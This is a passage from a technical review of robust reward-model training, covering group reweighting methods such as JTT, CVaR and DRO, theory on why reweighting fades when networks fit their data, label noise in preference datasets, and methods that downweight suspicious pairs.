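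On CMNIST, which has the same proportions as the worked example, ARL barely helped. Its test accuracy was 20.7%, compared with 13.8% for ERM and 68.4% for EIIL. Its training accuracy was 88.9%, higher than ERM's 86.3% and the 85% achievable from colour alone. The extra weight may have led the network to memorise some of the exceptions while it continued to use colour for the rest. In large networks, this kind of memorisation can cancel the effect of any weights.

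### Fixed weights and moving weights

JTT and CVaR both give more weight to examples with high losses, but JTT selects those examples once, while CVaR reselects them at every step. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on the benchmarks they used for JTT, and the table gives the worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
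| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |

CVaR DRO did better than ERM on every dataset, but the gain exceeded a few points only on CelebA. To find out why, Liu and colleagues recorded which examples CVaR DRO upweighted during training.

On Waterbirds, the best setting was α = 0.2, so CVaR DRO upweighted a fifth of the images at a time. At some points these included only 20% of the worst group, no more than a random fifth would contain. JTT's error set was only about a quarter as large as CVaR DRO's selection but included nearly 90% of that group. On CelebA, the best α was below 1%. CVaR DRO's selected examples came from the worst group slightly more often than JTT's did, but there were so few that 87% of the group received no extra weight. On MultiNLI, where α was 0.5, the worst group's share of CVaR DRO's selected examples fell steadily during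 training.

The fluctuations on Waterbirds likely occur because the extra weight moves away from a group once it has lowered that group's loss and other examples have the highest losses. The model can then return to the shortcut, as it did in the second round of the worked example. JTT instead keeps the extra weight on the original mistakes even after the new model has learned to classify them correctly.

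Liu and colleagues tested this difference by training JTT's final model on Waterbirds and recomputing the error set from that model's own mistakes during training. They retuned the settings for each recomputation interval.

| Error set recomputed | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every 10 epochs | 89.2% | 77.1% |
| Every 20 epochs | 86.3% | 72.1% |
| Every 30 epochs | 91.4% | 86.8% |
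| Every 50 epochs | 93.1% | 88.6% |
| Never (standard JTT) | 93.3% | 86.7% |

Updating the weights frequently removed most or all of JTT's advantage over ERM on the worst group. Updating every 30 or 50 epochs did no harm, so the weights can change during the run, but they apparently have to stay fixed long enough for the model to learn from them. The results come from a single dataset, and the drop from 77.1% to 72.1% between the two shortest intervals suggests that some of the variation is noise.

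Weights that shift during training can reduce accuracy even when the groups are known. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), a study of extracting structured labels from text, standard DRO lowered the average group loss compared with ordinary fine-tuning but reduced two measures of label accuracy by 2.11 and 1.35 points. A version designed for more stable reweighting raised both by 1.13 points.

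## Does reweighting change what a large network learns?

Two theoretical results suggest that reweighting may change less than its users hope. The first is that if an adversary can reweight the pairs freely, the reward model with the fewest errors on the pooled data is also the best one in the worst case. This applies however long the reward model is trained. The second is that a network large enough to fit every training example can end up the same whatever the weights. This result depends on long training, so it may not apply to most reward models, which are trained on each pair only once or twice.

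### Fewest errors on average, fewest in the worst case

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, studied DRO over f-divergence balls, a family that includes the chi-square and KL balls. They proved that, when performance is measured by errors rather than losses, the model with the lower error rate on the training distribution also has the lower worst-case error rate, unless both worst-case rates are 100%. This is because each prediction is either right or wrong, so the adversary can only move weight from right predictions to wrong ones. How much this raises the error rate depends on how many predictions are wrong, not on which ones.

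*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for CVaR, the error rate on the worst fraction α of the data is the overall error rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 100%. In the length-and-accuracy example, following length gives the wrong answer on 15% of pairs, and following accuracy does so on 25%.

| Share of pairs in the worst case (α) | Errors when following length | Errors when following accuracy |
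|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15% | 25% |
| 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 25% | 60% | 100% |
| 15% or less | 100% | 100% |

No value of α favours accuracy. The shortcut wins until α reaches 15%, and then the two rules tie.

Hu and colleagues extend their result to a class of losses that includes the Bradley–Terry loss, which reward models train on instead of error counts. With unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, DRO has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. The CVaR solutions calculated earlier fit this pattern, since length outweighed accuracy until both coefficients reached zero. At α = 0.5, the coefficient of length was 2.9 times that of accuracy, up from 1.6 times under ordinary training. DRO left the ranking of these pairs unchanged but made the scores depend relatively more on length, which could affect a language model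 trained to maximise them.

With limited data and an ordinary network, the result is weaker. Any point where DRO training settles is also a point where ordinary training could settle with a "steeper" loss, one that penalises large errors more heavily. Hashimoto and colleagues minimise a loss of this kind. Hu and colleagues warn that steeper losses make a model more sensitive to outliers but don't generally make its classifications more robust.

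Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, finds the same problem in many other criteria that penalise high losses. Criteria that sometimes push a low loss back up can avoid this problem, but Holland judged them by accuracy, average test loss and the size of the network's weights, so we can learn little from the results about neglected groups.

Zhai and colleagues propose choosing at random among several models. In our example, tossing a coin to choose between the two rules for each pair gives an expected error rate of 62.5% on the worst 15% of pairs, compared with 100% for either rule alone. The drawback is a 20% overall error rate.

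### Restricting what the adversary can change

Hu and colleagues blame the adversary's excessive freedom. Their remedy is to divide the data into groups and let the adversary change only the groups' proportions. For a chi-square ball with a fairly small radius δ, the worst-case error rate is then

overall error rate + √δ × (standard deviation of the error rate across groups),

where larger groups count for more in the standard deviation. The same formula covers an unrestricted adversary if every pair is its own group. With δ = 0.5, it gives these worst-case error rates:

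| What the adversary can reweight | Following length | Following accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Any pair | 40% | 56% |
| Two groups: longer answer won or lost | 40% | 25% |
| Two groups: more accurate answer won or lost | 15% | 56% |

Grouping the data by either length or accuracy makes the other the better rule. Hu and colleagues expect users to choose the groups based on their knowledge of what might change, rather than infer them from the data.

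They tested the remedy with linear models on eight datasets. Four of the tests are closest to preference data because their groups were subcategories within each class, so the results don't come from balancing the classes. In all four, unrestricted DRO had a higher worst-case error rate than ERM, and grouped DRO had a lower one. On a dataset of letters of the alphabet, the worst-case rates were 52.1% for ERM, 60.1% for unrestricted DRO and 43.0% for grouped DRO. However, overall error on that dataset rose from 17.5% with ERM to 34.2% with grouped DRO.

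### When the model fits every example

Even correct groups may not help a model that can fit all its training data. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, analyse any method that repeatedly assigns weights to the training examples and reduces the weighted loss. This class includes group DRO, many other forms of DRO, and the second training run of JTT. They prove that such a method ends at the same solution as ERM under the following conditions:

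- The loss is the squared difference between the model's output and a target number.
- The model is linear and no training input is a weighted sum of the others, or it is an extremely wide network that behaves almost like such a model.
- The weights settle at fixed values, all above zero.
- Both methods start from the same point and train with small steps for an unlimited time.

CVaR can violate the third condition, because it gives many examples no weight and may keep changing which ones it selects.

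In the linear case, each training step adds a combination of the training inputs to the model's parameters. Only one setting of the parameters reachable in this way fits every example exactly, so reweighting the examples changes the path training takes but not the solution it reaches.

We can reproduce this by adding memorisation to the length-and-accuracy example. Suppose each pair also has one feature that no other pair shares, such as an unusual phrase. We train a linear model on many pairs with the squared loss and a target margin of 1, giving weight λ to pairs in which the longer answer lost and weight 1 to the rest.

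| Model | Coefficient of accuracy | Coefficient of length |
|---|---|---|
| No unique features, λ = 1 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| No unique features, λ = 17/3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Unique features, any λ, trained until every pair fits | 0.29 | 0.60 |

Without the unique features, upweighting removes the reliance on length. With them, the model can memorise the exceptions and keep relying on length. New pairs don't contain the memorised phrases, so the model ranks them by length whenever length and accuracy conflict. Memorisation is slow, though, because the model learns each unique feature's weight from a single pair. If training stops early enough, the coefficients are still close to 0.50 and 0.

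Unlike the squared loss, the Bradley–Terry loss never reaches zero, so a model that already ranks every training pair correctly can always lower it by scaling up its scores. The loss on a pair with a large margin Δ is about e^(−Δ). Counting that pair λ times is like subtracting ln λ from its margin, since λe^(−Δ) = e^(−(Δ − ln λ)). For λ = 17/3 this subtracts 1.73, which is a large change to a margin of 2 but a negligible one to a margin of 50.

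For linear models with this loss, Zhai and colleagues prove that the relative sizes of the coefficients approach those of the max-margin classifier, which maximises the smallest margin for parameters of a given overall size. This classifier doesn't depend on the weights. In the example with unique features, its coefficients for accuracy and length have the same ratio as in the last row of the table. The proof doesn't extend to wide networks without regularisation, because their parameters grow without limit and they stop behaving like linear models.

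Regularisation can make the example weights matter again, but only if it stops the model from fitting the training data closely. In the limit of a very wide network trained with the squared loss, if the training loss falls below ε, the regularised model's outputs differ from those of ordinary ERM by at most an amount proportional to √ε. Zhai and colleagues illustrated this by training a linear model on six images of digits. With a penalty of 0.1 on changes to the parameters, ERM, reweighting with fixed weights and group DRO all reached the same solution. With a penalty of 10, the solutions differed, and the training loss stayed above zero.

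The IRM penalty is not a weighting method, so these theorems don't cover it. But it also shrinks as a reward model fits its pairs, because pairs with large positive margins contribute almost nothing to it.

### Experiments with large networks

The theory followed experiments in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), where Byrd and Lipton trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear relation to the share of images classified as dogs. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on an image's label, similar to the 78% among models that differed only in their random starting point. Flipping 5% of the training labels didn't change the result, since the network could still fit them all.

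A penalty on large parameters restored some of the effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Removing examples from one class also had a lasting effect. This suggests that, instead of upweighting in the memorisation example, one could discard pairs in which the longer answer won until the two groups are equal in size. The coefficients would then be 0.50 and 0 even after full memorisation, but this would remove 70% of the pairs.

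*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a theoretical account of the fading effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports results consistent with the original experiments.

Sagawa and colleagues found much the same with group DRO, which had the correct group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

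| Dataset | ERM, fully trained | Group DRO, fully trained | ERM, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Fully trained networks fitted nearly all their training data, and group DRO then had little or no advantage on CelebA and MultiNLI. Waterbirds is a partial exception, so the theorem's exact equality doesn't hold for every real network. Stopping training early made group DRO much better on all three datasets, but it also lowered training accuracy, as the theory requires. On MultiNLI, group DRO's average training accuracy fell from 99.3% to 86.1%.

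Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting can work with early stopping on easier tasks, but they cite two large comparisons as evidence that it brought no significant improvement in real applications. Zhai returns to these theorems in the doctoral thesis *Contextures* (2025) and concludes that reweighting usually doesn't work as expected when the data distribution changes.

### How long do reward models train?

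Most reward model training stops long before the point that the theorems describe. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's early RLHF model InstructGPT, reports training for a single epoch because more epochs quickly led to overfitting. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on a language model, describes a "catastrophic collapse" in reward models' performance on a second epoch over the same data. Cohere instead trained for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality samples, then moved to about 350,000 better ones. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) also uses one epoch, for models with up to 32 billion parameters.

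But this practice isn't universal. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark paper whose authors also trained many reward models, calls one epoch standard but notes that several recent reward models were trained for longer. Eight of the 18 best models it lists were trained for two epochs. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), training usually lasted one or two epochs, and accuracy on held-out pairs didn't fall significantly even after five. But stable average accuracy doesn't show that reweighting still works, because the fully trained networks in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments also did well on average.

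A reward model trained on each pair only once has little chance to memorise it, so weights should still affect what it learns. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) analyses a simplified case with a fixed set of answers that start with equal scores. After one training step, the difference between two answers' scores is proportional to the difference between their net wins (wins minus losses). Counting a comparison λ times would therefore change the scores directly.

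A few more epochs may be enough to change this. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) found in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* that small reward models had memorised most of their training pairs after three epochs, although validation results were best after one. JTT could cause similar memorisation within a single epoch, since at λ = 6 the model trains on each misclassified pair six times. Multiplying each such pair's loss by six in a single update would avoid the repetition but make that update larger.

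Starting from a pretrained model may delay the problem, but doesn't remove it. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, a task that usually takes three or four epochs. With the most extreme weights, the share of sentence pairs classified as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to settle. Pretraining also changes the starting point, which in Zhai and colleagues' theory affects the final solution even when the weights don't. A pretrained model that already represents accuracy well might therefore need less correction.

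Reweighting is more likely to matter when only the last layer is trained. A reward model with 4,096 features in that layer can't meet the argument's condition that no input is a weighted sum of the others if it trains on 30,000 pairs. Unless some setting of the layer ranks every pair correctly, the Bradley–Terry loss has a minimum at finite scores, and the weights affect where it is. Reweighting is less likely to matter if the features come from a network that has already memorised the same pairs, which is another reason to retrain on held-out data. The effect also disappears if the retraining set is very small, as it can be in SELF, because a few hundred pairs are easy to fit with thousands of features.

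No one appears to have directly tested when weights stop having an effect in reward models. Such a test would train weighted and unweighted reward models on the same pairs for an increasing number of epochs, then compare their accuracy on new pairs in which the shorter answer won. It would also need to record how many training pairs each model ranked correctly, because in theory the point at which weights lose their effect depends on how closely the model fits its data rather than on the number of epochs.

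## Are high-loss preference pairs neglected cases or wrong labels?

A reward model can have a high loss on a pair because the pair belongs to a neglected group or because the rater marked the wrong answer. If the model follows a shortcut and raters make mistakes at random, wrong labels outnumber neglected cases among the model's errors whenever rater mistakes are more common than pairs on which the shortcut picks the worse answer. Estimates of the share of wrong labels in public preference datasets range from 15% to 42%. Upweighting the model's errors to help a small group would therefore mostly upweight wrong labels.

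### How many labels are wrong?

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, reproduce estimates that Gao, Alon and Metzler published in 2024.

| Dataset | Content | Estimated share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Chatbot answers | 15–37% |
| TL;DR | Summaries of Reddit posts | 21–27% |
| Chatbot Arena | Chatbot answers | 22–36% |
| WebGPT | Answers based on web searches | 35% |
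| SHP | Reddit replies | 36–42% |

For Anthropic's dialogue dataset, Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate of 20% to 30%. All these datasets are more than two years old, and newer ones may differ. The estimates probably include more than accidental errors. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the affected pairs as "corrupted or inconsistent", and some of the inconsistency may come from raters who want different things. The example below instead assumes that one answer in each pair is truly better.

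### An example with a quarter of the labels wrong

In a hypothetical dataset of 100,000 preference pairs, a shortcut points to the better answer in 95,000 ordinary pairs and to the worse one in the other 5,000. Raters mislabel a random 25% of the pairs in each group. The reference model follows the shortcut.

| Kind of pair | Label | Number of pairs | Reference model agrees with label |
|---|---|---|---|
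| Ordinary | Correct | 71,250 | Yes |
| Ordinary | Wrong | 23,750 | No |
| Misleading shortcut | Correct | 3,750 | No |
| Misleading shortcut | Wrong | 1,250 | Yes |

Of the model's 27,500 errors, 23,750 (86%) are ordinary pairs with wrong labels, and 3,750 (14%) are the neglected cases that JTT is meant to find.

A mixed error set isn't always a problem. Most of JTT's error set on Waterbirds also came from outside the worst group, but those images were correctly labeled. Here the rest of the error set has wrong labels, which teach the model to prefer worse answers.

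If each error counts λ times, the correct labels on ordinary pairs have a total weight of 71,250 and the wrong ones 23,750λ, so the wrong labels outweigh the correct ones once λ exceeds 3. If the final model can recognise both the shortcut and true quality, the Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when the better answer outscores the worse one by ln(3/λ) on ordinary pairs and by ln(3λ) on misleading ones.

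| λ | Better minus worse answer, ordinary pairs | Better minus worse answer, misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ERM) | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 1.79 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.20 |
| 6 | −0.69 | 2.89 |

Ordinary training already ranks every pair correctly, because random labeling mistakes shrink the score differences without reversing them, so upweighting can only make the ranking worse. With an upweighting factor of λ = 6, the value JTT used on CivilComments, the model ranks all 95,000 ordinary pairs incorrectly. In general, upweighting reverses the ranking once λ exceeds (1 − ε)/ε, where ε is the share of wrong labels. This limit is 19 when 5% of labels are wrong and 1.5 when 40% are.

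The premise behind error upweighting is more plausible for a common, known shortcut such as length than for a rare, unknown one, because the group of pairs that contradict the shortcut is large. In the data that Zhao and colleagues used, the chosen answer is longer in 58% of pairs. If a random quarter of those labels were wrong, the longer answer would truly be better in 66% of pairs. A model that followed length would then disagree with the label on 42% of pairs, and in 61% of those the shorter answer would truly be better.

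### Outliers and distributionally robust training

CVaR fails in this example too. At α = 0.5, it can give a pair up to twice its usual weight, which is enough for the wrong labels to have the same total weight as the correct ones. The worst-case loss is then smallest when the reward model gives every answer the same score.

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) saw a similar weakness when they trained small networks with ERM, CVaR and chi-square DRO on 5,049 records from COMPAS, the criminal-records dataset whose labels Lahoti and colleagues also suspected of being noisy. Both DRO methods did worse than ERM, on average and on the worst group by race or sex, and their test accuracy jumped up and down between epochs. Zhai and colleagues ruled out an optimisation problem because the losses fell steadily throughout.

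They then did the following five times: train an ERM model and delete the 200 training examples with the highest loss. On the remaining 4,049 examples, DRO became accurate and stable. Randomly flipping 20% of the remaining labels barely affected ERM but made DRO inaccurate and unstable again. The label-flipping result is more convincing than the deletion result, because deleting the hardest fifth of a dataset could make training smoother even if those examples were correctly labelled and came from people the model served badly.

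Their remedy, distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO), changes how each training batch is used:

1. Compute the loss on every example in the batch and sort the examples by loss.
2. Ignore the share ε with the highest losses.
3. Apply CVaR or chi-square DRO to the rest and update the model.

The ignored examples stay in the dataset, so they can count again if their loss falls. The table shows worst-group accuracy for models that Zhai and colleagues selected using group labels in the validation data.

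| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-square DRO | Chi-square with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

DORO improved on the matching DRO method every time, although the chi-square gain on CelebA is well within the variation between runs. Training also became steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average accuracy across epochs was 11.5 points for CVaR, 4.0 for CVaR with DORO, and 0.7 for ERM.

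The best ε on CelebA was 0.5%, and worst-group accuracy fell when ε was much larger. The estimated noise in preference data is at least 30 times as high, and at such levels the method's guarantee is vacuous. It bounds the worst group's loss by the larger of three times the trimmed CVaR and (3σ/α)·√(ε/(1 − ε)), where σ is an upper limit on the root-mean-square loss. With α = 5% and ε = 25%, the second quantity is 35σ, but the mean loss of a group that makes up 5% of the data can never exceed σ/√0.05, or 4.5σ, under any training method.

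Trimming also depends on what the model has already learned. If the model in the worked example ranked answers by quality, its errors would be exactly the 25,000 wrongly labelled pairs, and trimming the 25% of pairs with the highest loss would remove them all. If it followed the shortcut, the same rule would remove about 3,400 of the 3,750 correctly labelled pairs where the shortcut misleads. The 1,250 wrongly labelled pairs in that group would remain, because their labels agree with the shortcut, and they would outnumber the remaining correctly labelled ones by more than three to one.

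### Methods that trust suspicious pairs less

Several preference-learning methods do the reverse of JTT and give less weight to pairs that are hard to fit. Three of the four below build on direct preference optimisation (DPO) or similar methods, which train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's score is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry loss, so the same questions about high-loss pairs arise.

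RE-PO estimates how likely each label is to be correct. If η is the estimated reliability of the rater, the confidence in a label with margin Δ works out as

w = σ(Δ + ln(η/(1 − η))).

RE-PO trains on the recorded label with weight w, its confidence in that label, and on the opposite label with weight 1 − w. It then sets η to the average confidence in that rater's labels. Ordinary training pushes the margin Δ up with a force of 1 − σ(Δ), and RE-PO with a force of w − σ(Δ). For η = 0.9, RE-PO lowers the force from 0.88 to 0.43 at a margin of −2, and from 0.99 to 0.05 at a margin of −5. By this formula, the net force on the pair still pushes towards the recorded label whenever η is above one half, although it can become very weak. This differs from Cao and colleagues' statement that a low confidence flips the direction of training.

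Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to compare answers with reference answers and can adjust the score for length. Adding RE-PO to DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% for a Mistral model and from 40.8% to 44.1% for a Llama model. The training data for these runs didn't identify raters, so the method treated all labels as coming from one rater. When the models were trained on MultiPref, which identifies its 227 raters, the win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. But with one of the four training objectives, softening all the labels worked better than RE-PO on the Mistral model.

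*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) proposes Geometric Anchor Preference Optimization (GAPO), which instead weights pairs by how much their margins fall when the model changes slightly. For each batch, it shifts the model's parameters a small amount in the direction that most reduces the batch's average margin, then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins fall furthest. With 20% of labels flipped at random, a Mistral model trained with GAPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 27.8%, compared with 27.4% for a DRO-based variant of DPO and 25.1% for SimPO, a related method without the reweighting.

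Cho and colleagues also flipped labels depending on answer length, so that shorter answers seemed better. GAPO was the most robust, while the DRO-based variant performed worse than ordinary DPO once 20% or more of the labels were flipped. GAPO's robustness counts as a success here because the experimenters knew that the preference for short answers was artificial. If a real minority of users preferred short answers, the recorded pairs could look the same, and a method that resisted them would wrongly ignore that minority's preference.

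*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) introduces RW-DPO, which gives each preference pair a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 means ordinary training, one half means the pair has no influence, and 0 means the method reverses the label. A penalty keeps the weight at exactly 1 unless the model contradicts the label strongly enough. Luo et al. trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 19,852 pairs and compared its answers with those of a model trained with DPO on the original labels.

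| Labels flipped | DPO | RW-DPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.4% | 53.7% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 55.1% | 54.0% |

A win rate of 50% would mean that the answers were as good as those from the original labels. PLC-DPO, which also corrects individual labels, did about as well as RW-DPO, but Luo and colleagues found that it corrected flipped pairs no more often than expected by chance. For example, when 20% of the labels were flipped, 20% of its total correction went to them. A better win rate is therefore not evidence that a method has identified which labels are wrong.

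Of the four methods, only collaborative reward modelling trains separate reward models in its main experiments. Two models train side by side, and each picks the lowest-loss pairs in a batch for the other to learn from. This is meant to stop a model from reinforcing its own mistakes. At the start of each epoch, the method also orders the pairs from the largest margin to the smallest. Zhang and colleagues trained on Anthropic's dialogue data with 40% of labels flipped and tested on RewardBench, a benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning. Accuracy was 64.4% for an ordinary reward model, 67.6% for a single model that discarded its own high-loss pairs, and 74.4% for the collaborative method.

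The improvement was uneven. Reasoning accuracy rose from 72.5% to 86.2%, but accuracy on the benchmark's hard chat comparisons fell from 44.1% to 34.9%. Hard chat accuracy also fell, from 59.0% to 54.2%, with another training set and the same share of flipped labels. Discarding high-loss pairs may have removed examples the models needed for difficult comparisons. At 20% flipped labels, the changes in hard chat accuracy were small and went in both directions.

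### How often were the discounted pairs mislabelled?

When experimenters flip the labels themselves, they can check which pairs a method distrusts.

| Method | Labels flipped | Pairs examined | Share of these with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAPO | 20% | Fifth with the lowest weights | 30% |
| RW-DPO | 10–30% | Pairs with a weight below 1 | 24–50% |
| Ordinary reward model | 40% | 40% with the highest loss | 78% |
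| Collaborative reward modelling | 40% | 40% with the highest loss | 83% |

In every row, flipped labels are about 1.5 to 2.4 times as common among the suspicious pairs as in the whole dataset. This signal is useful on average but unreliable for any single pair, since seven in ten of the pairs GAPO discounted most had their original labels. RW-DPO flagged only 30% to 31% of the flipped pairs, along with 11% to 13% of the others. In simulations that flipped only clear-cut comparisons, 91% of its flags were correct, so the method works much better when the model's margins are informative.

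The 78% figure is most relevant to JTT, because with 40% of labels flipped, upweighting the high-loss pairs of an ordinary reward model would mainly upweight flipped labels. However, random flips are an easy error to study, and 40% is at the top of the estimated range.

Zhang and colleagues also trained three reward models on Anthropic's data without adding any label flips: one on the half of the pairs with the lowest average loss, one on the half with the highest, and one on all the pairs. They used each reward model to train a language model, then had GPT-4 compare that model's responses on helpfulness prompts with reference answers. The low-loss half led to 41% wins and 22% losses, the full dataset to 32% and 25%, and the high-loss half to 20% and 30%.

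High-loss pairs therefore seem less useful on average in real data too, but the printed examples differ. In one, the chosen answer explains how to steal a neighbour's jewellery and the rejected answer declines to help, which looks like a wrong label. In another, a new cat owner asks what they need, and the rater preferred the reply "What do you want to know?" to a paragraph of advice. That may be a mistake, or the rater may have wanted a short clarifying question. Average win rates can't show whether discarding their pairs leaves people with such preferences worse off.

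### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven and colleagues studied which pairs a reward model can predict and which it has to memorise, using two datasets of human preferences. PRISM has 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 users, with answers from 21 language models. The English subset of Community Alignment has 137,000 pairs from about 770 users, with answers from a single model.

For each dataset, they trained the same 1-billion-parameter reward model on 25 overlapping subsets. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets, and all of a user's pairs were included or left out together. For every pair, this gives the average probability that the model assigns to the user's choice after training on the pair, and the average after training without any of that user's data. A large difference means that the model memorised the pair. For most pairs both probabilities were high, and large differences were rare.

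They then trained a small network to predict these averages from 84 features of the answers, such as length, politeness and compliance, together with information about the users and models. The network explained 56% of the variation in training fit and 52% in held-out prediction on PRISM, compared with 63% and 38% on Community Alignment.

PRISM users rated answers from 1 to 100, so the gap between two ratings indicates how strong a preference is. The larger the gap, the better the model fitted the pair after training on it, but the gap made little difference to held-out prediction except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation of memory, because an ideal model would predict the obvious cases and memorise the close ones. The training objective on PRISM used the gap, which could explain part of the pattern. But Verhoeven and colleagues found a similar pattern on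 Community Alignment, where they estimated the gap from other users' judgements and the model never saw it.

Users are more likely to mislabel a pair by accident when the two answers seem about equally good than when they rate one answer far above the other. If such slips caused most held-out errors, these errors should become rarer as the rating gap grows. On PRISM they mostly don't, which suggests that many of these errors reflect real preferences that the model has not learned.

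On PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which language model had produced each answer. The reward models gave higher scores to the styles of certain language models, which users also tended to prefer. When a user instead chose an answer from a usually less popular model, the reward models predicted that choice much worse if the pair was held out of training, but only moderately worse if they had trained on it. In effect, the reward models used authorship as a shortcut for predicting preferences and memorised the pairs where it failed.

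On Community Alignment, held-out prediction was unusually poor for users with at most a secondary education. Almost all of them came from a second recruitment wave, designed to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed, and treat the effect as a by-product of how the data were collected. It could also be the problem robust reward learning is meant to fix, where the model predicts a group's preferences badly. Or people in the second wave may have labelled less carefully. We can't tell from the probabilities alone which explanation is right.

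The models relied more on simple features such as length when predicting unseen pairs than when predicting pairs from their training data. They predicted well when the chosen answer was longer or complied with the request, but had to memorise pairs where the shorter answer or a refusal was chosen. A separate analysis of the model's internal features gave consistent results on PRISM. The most memorised pairs in that dataset often had very brief chosen answers, sometimes a single word, while pairs with middling probabilities often involved political controversies.

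These are correlations, and with only five held-out runs per pair the estimates are noisy. A smaller experiment on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model gave very similar results, but models above 10 billion parameters might behave differently.

### Would held-out errors be a better guide?

Held-out errors should be better for finding pairs that contradict a shortcut than the training errors of a model that has fitted its data. In the reward models that Verhoeven and colleagues trained, training errors would miss many of the short answers and refusals that the models had memorised, but held-out predictions still revealed them. This supports XRM's design and the use of held-out data when retraining the last layer.

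However, held-out errors don't distinguish neglected cases from wrong labels. In the worked example, a model that had learned the shortcut from other data would make the same 27,500 errors. Wrong labels can also look like a neglected group, because flipping the label on a pair whose long answer is better turns it into a pair in which the short answer won. Some of the short chosen answers that the models memorised may therefore be mislabelled.

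Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how well any method, whatever its loss function, can detect flipped labels from one label per pair. Even if we knew the true margin Δ exactly and thought a flip as likely as not, our best guess about whether the label had been flipped would be wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|Δ|), which is 27% at a margin of 1, 12% at 2 and 2% at 4. This is because, under the Bradley–Terry model, raters sometimes pick the lower-scoring answer even when no label is flipped. Finding every flip among n pairs requires margins of the order of ln n, or about 11.5 for 100,000 pairs.

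### What a second label would show

Collecting more labels on the same pair can distinguish neglected cases from wrong labels, because another rater will usually agree with the recorded label if the pair is a neglected case and disagree if the label is wrong. In the worked example, a new rater would agree with the recorded label on 75% of the neglected cases in the error set but on only 25% of the wrong labels. If new raters agree with the recorded label on a share c of the error set, the share of neglected cases in that set is (c − 0.25)/0.5.

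Here c would be 31.8%, which gives the correct answer of 14%. Relabelling a random sample of 1,000 errors would estimate this share to within about six percentage points. The calculation also requires the overall rate of wrong labels, which could be estimated by labelling a random sample of all pairs a second time. For example, when a quarter of labels are wrong, two independent raters agree on 62.5% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest estimating a dataset's noise by having experts or a stronger language model relabel a random 5% of it.

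Finding the individual neglected pairs takes more work. One way is to relabel the whole error set and keep only the pairs whose original label every new rater confirms.

| Confirmations required | Pairs left | Neglected cases among them | Extra labels used in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27,500 | 14% | 0 |
| 1 | 8,750 | 32% | 27,500 |
| 2 | 3,594 | 59% | 36,250 |
| 3 | 1,953 | 81% | 39,844 |

After three confirmations, the set has few enough wrong labels that upweighting it is much less risky, but it has lost more than half of the 3,750 neglected cases. Developers could recover some of these cases by keeping pairs on which most raters agree, instead of only those on which all raters agree.

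These figures assume that raters make mistakes independently. If most people prefer long answers even when the answers are inaccurate, new raters will repeat the original mistake and the wrong label will look reliable. The choice of raters matters too. For the poorly predicted users in Community Alignment, new labels from similar users would show whether the group's choices are consistent, whereas labels from everyone else might outvote them.

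## How can a method be tuned when worst-group accuracy cannot be measured?

Most methods that train without group labels still use those labels to choose settings, and they lose much or all of their advantage when the labels are unavailable. Some selection criteria that don't use group labels work nearly as well as those that do on standard benchmarks, but the best-tested ones compare accuracy between classes, which doesn't work for preference pairs in random order. Developers of reward models can instead tune on benchmarks with checked labels and named subsets, as long as they report results on other data.

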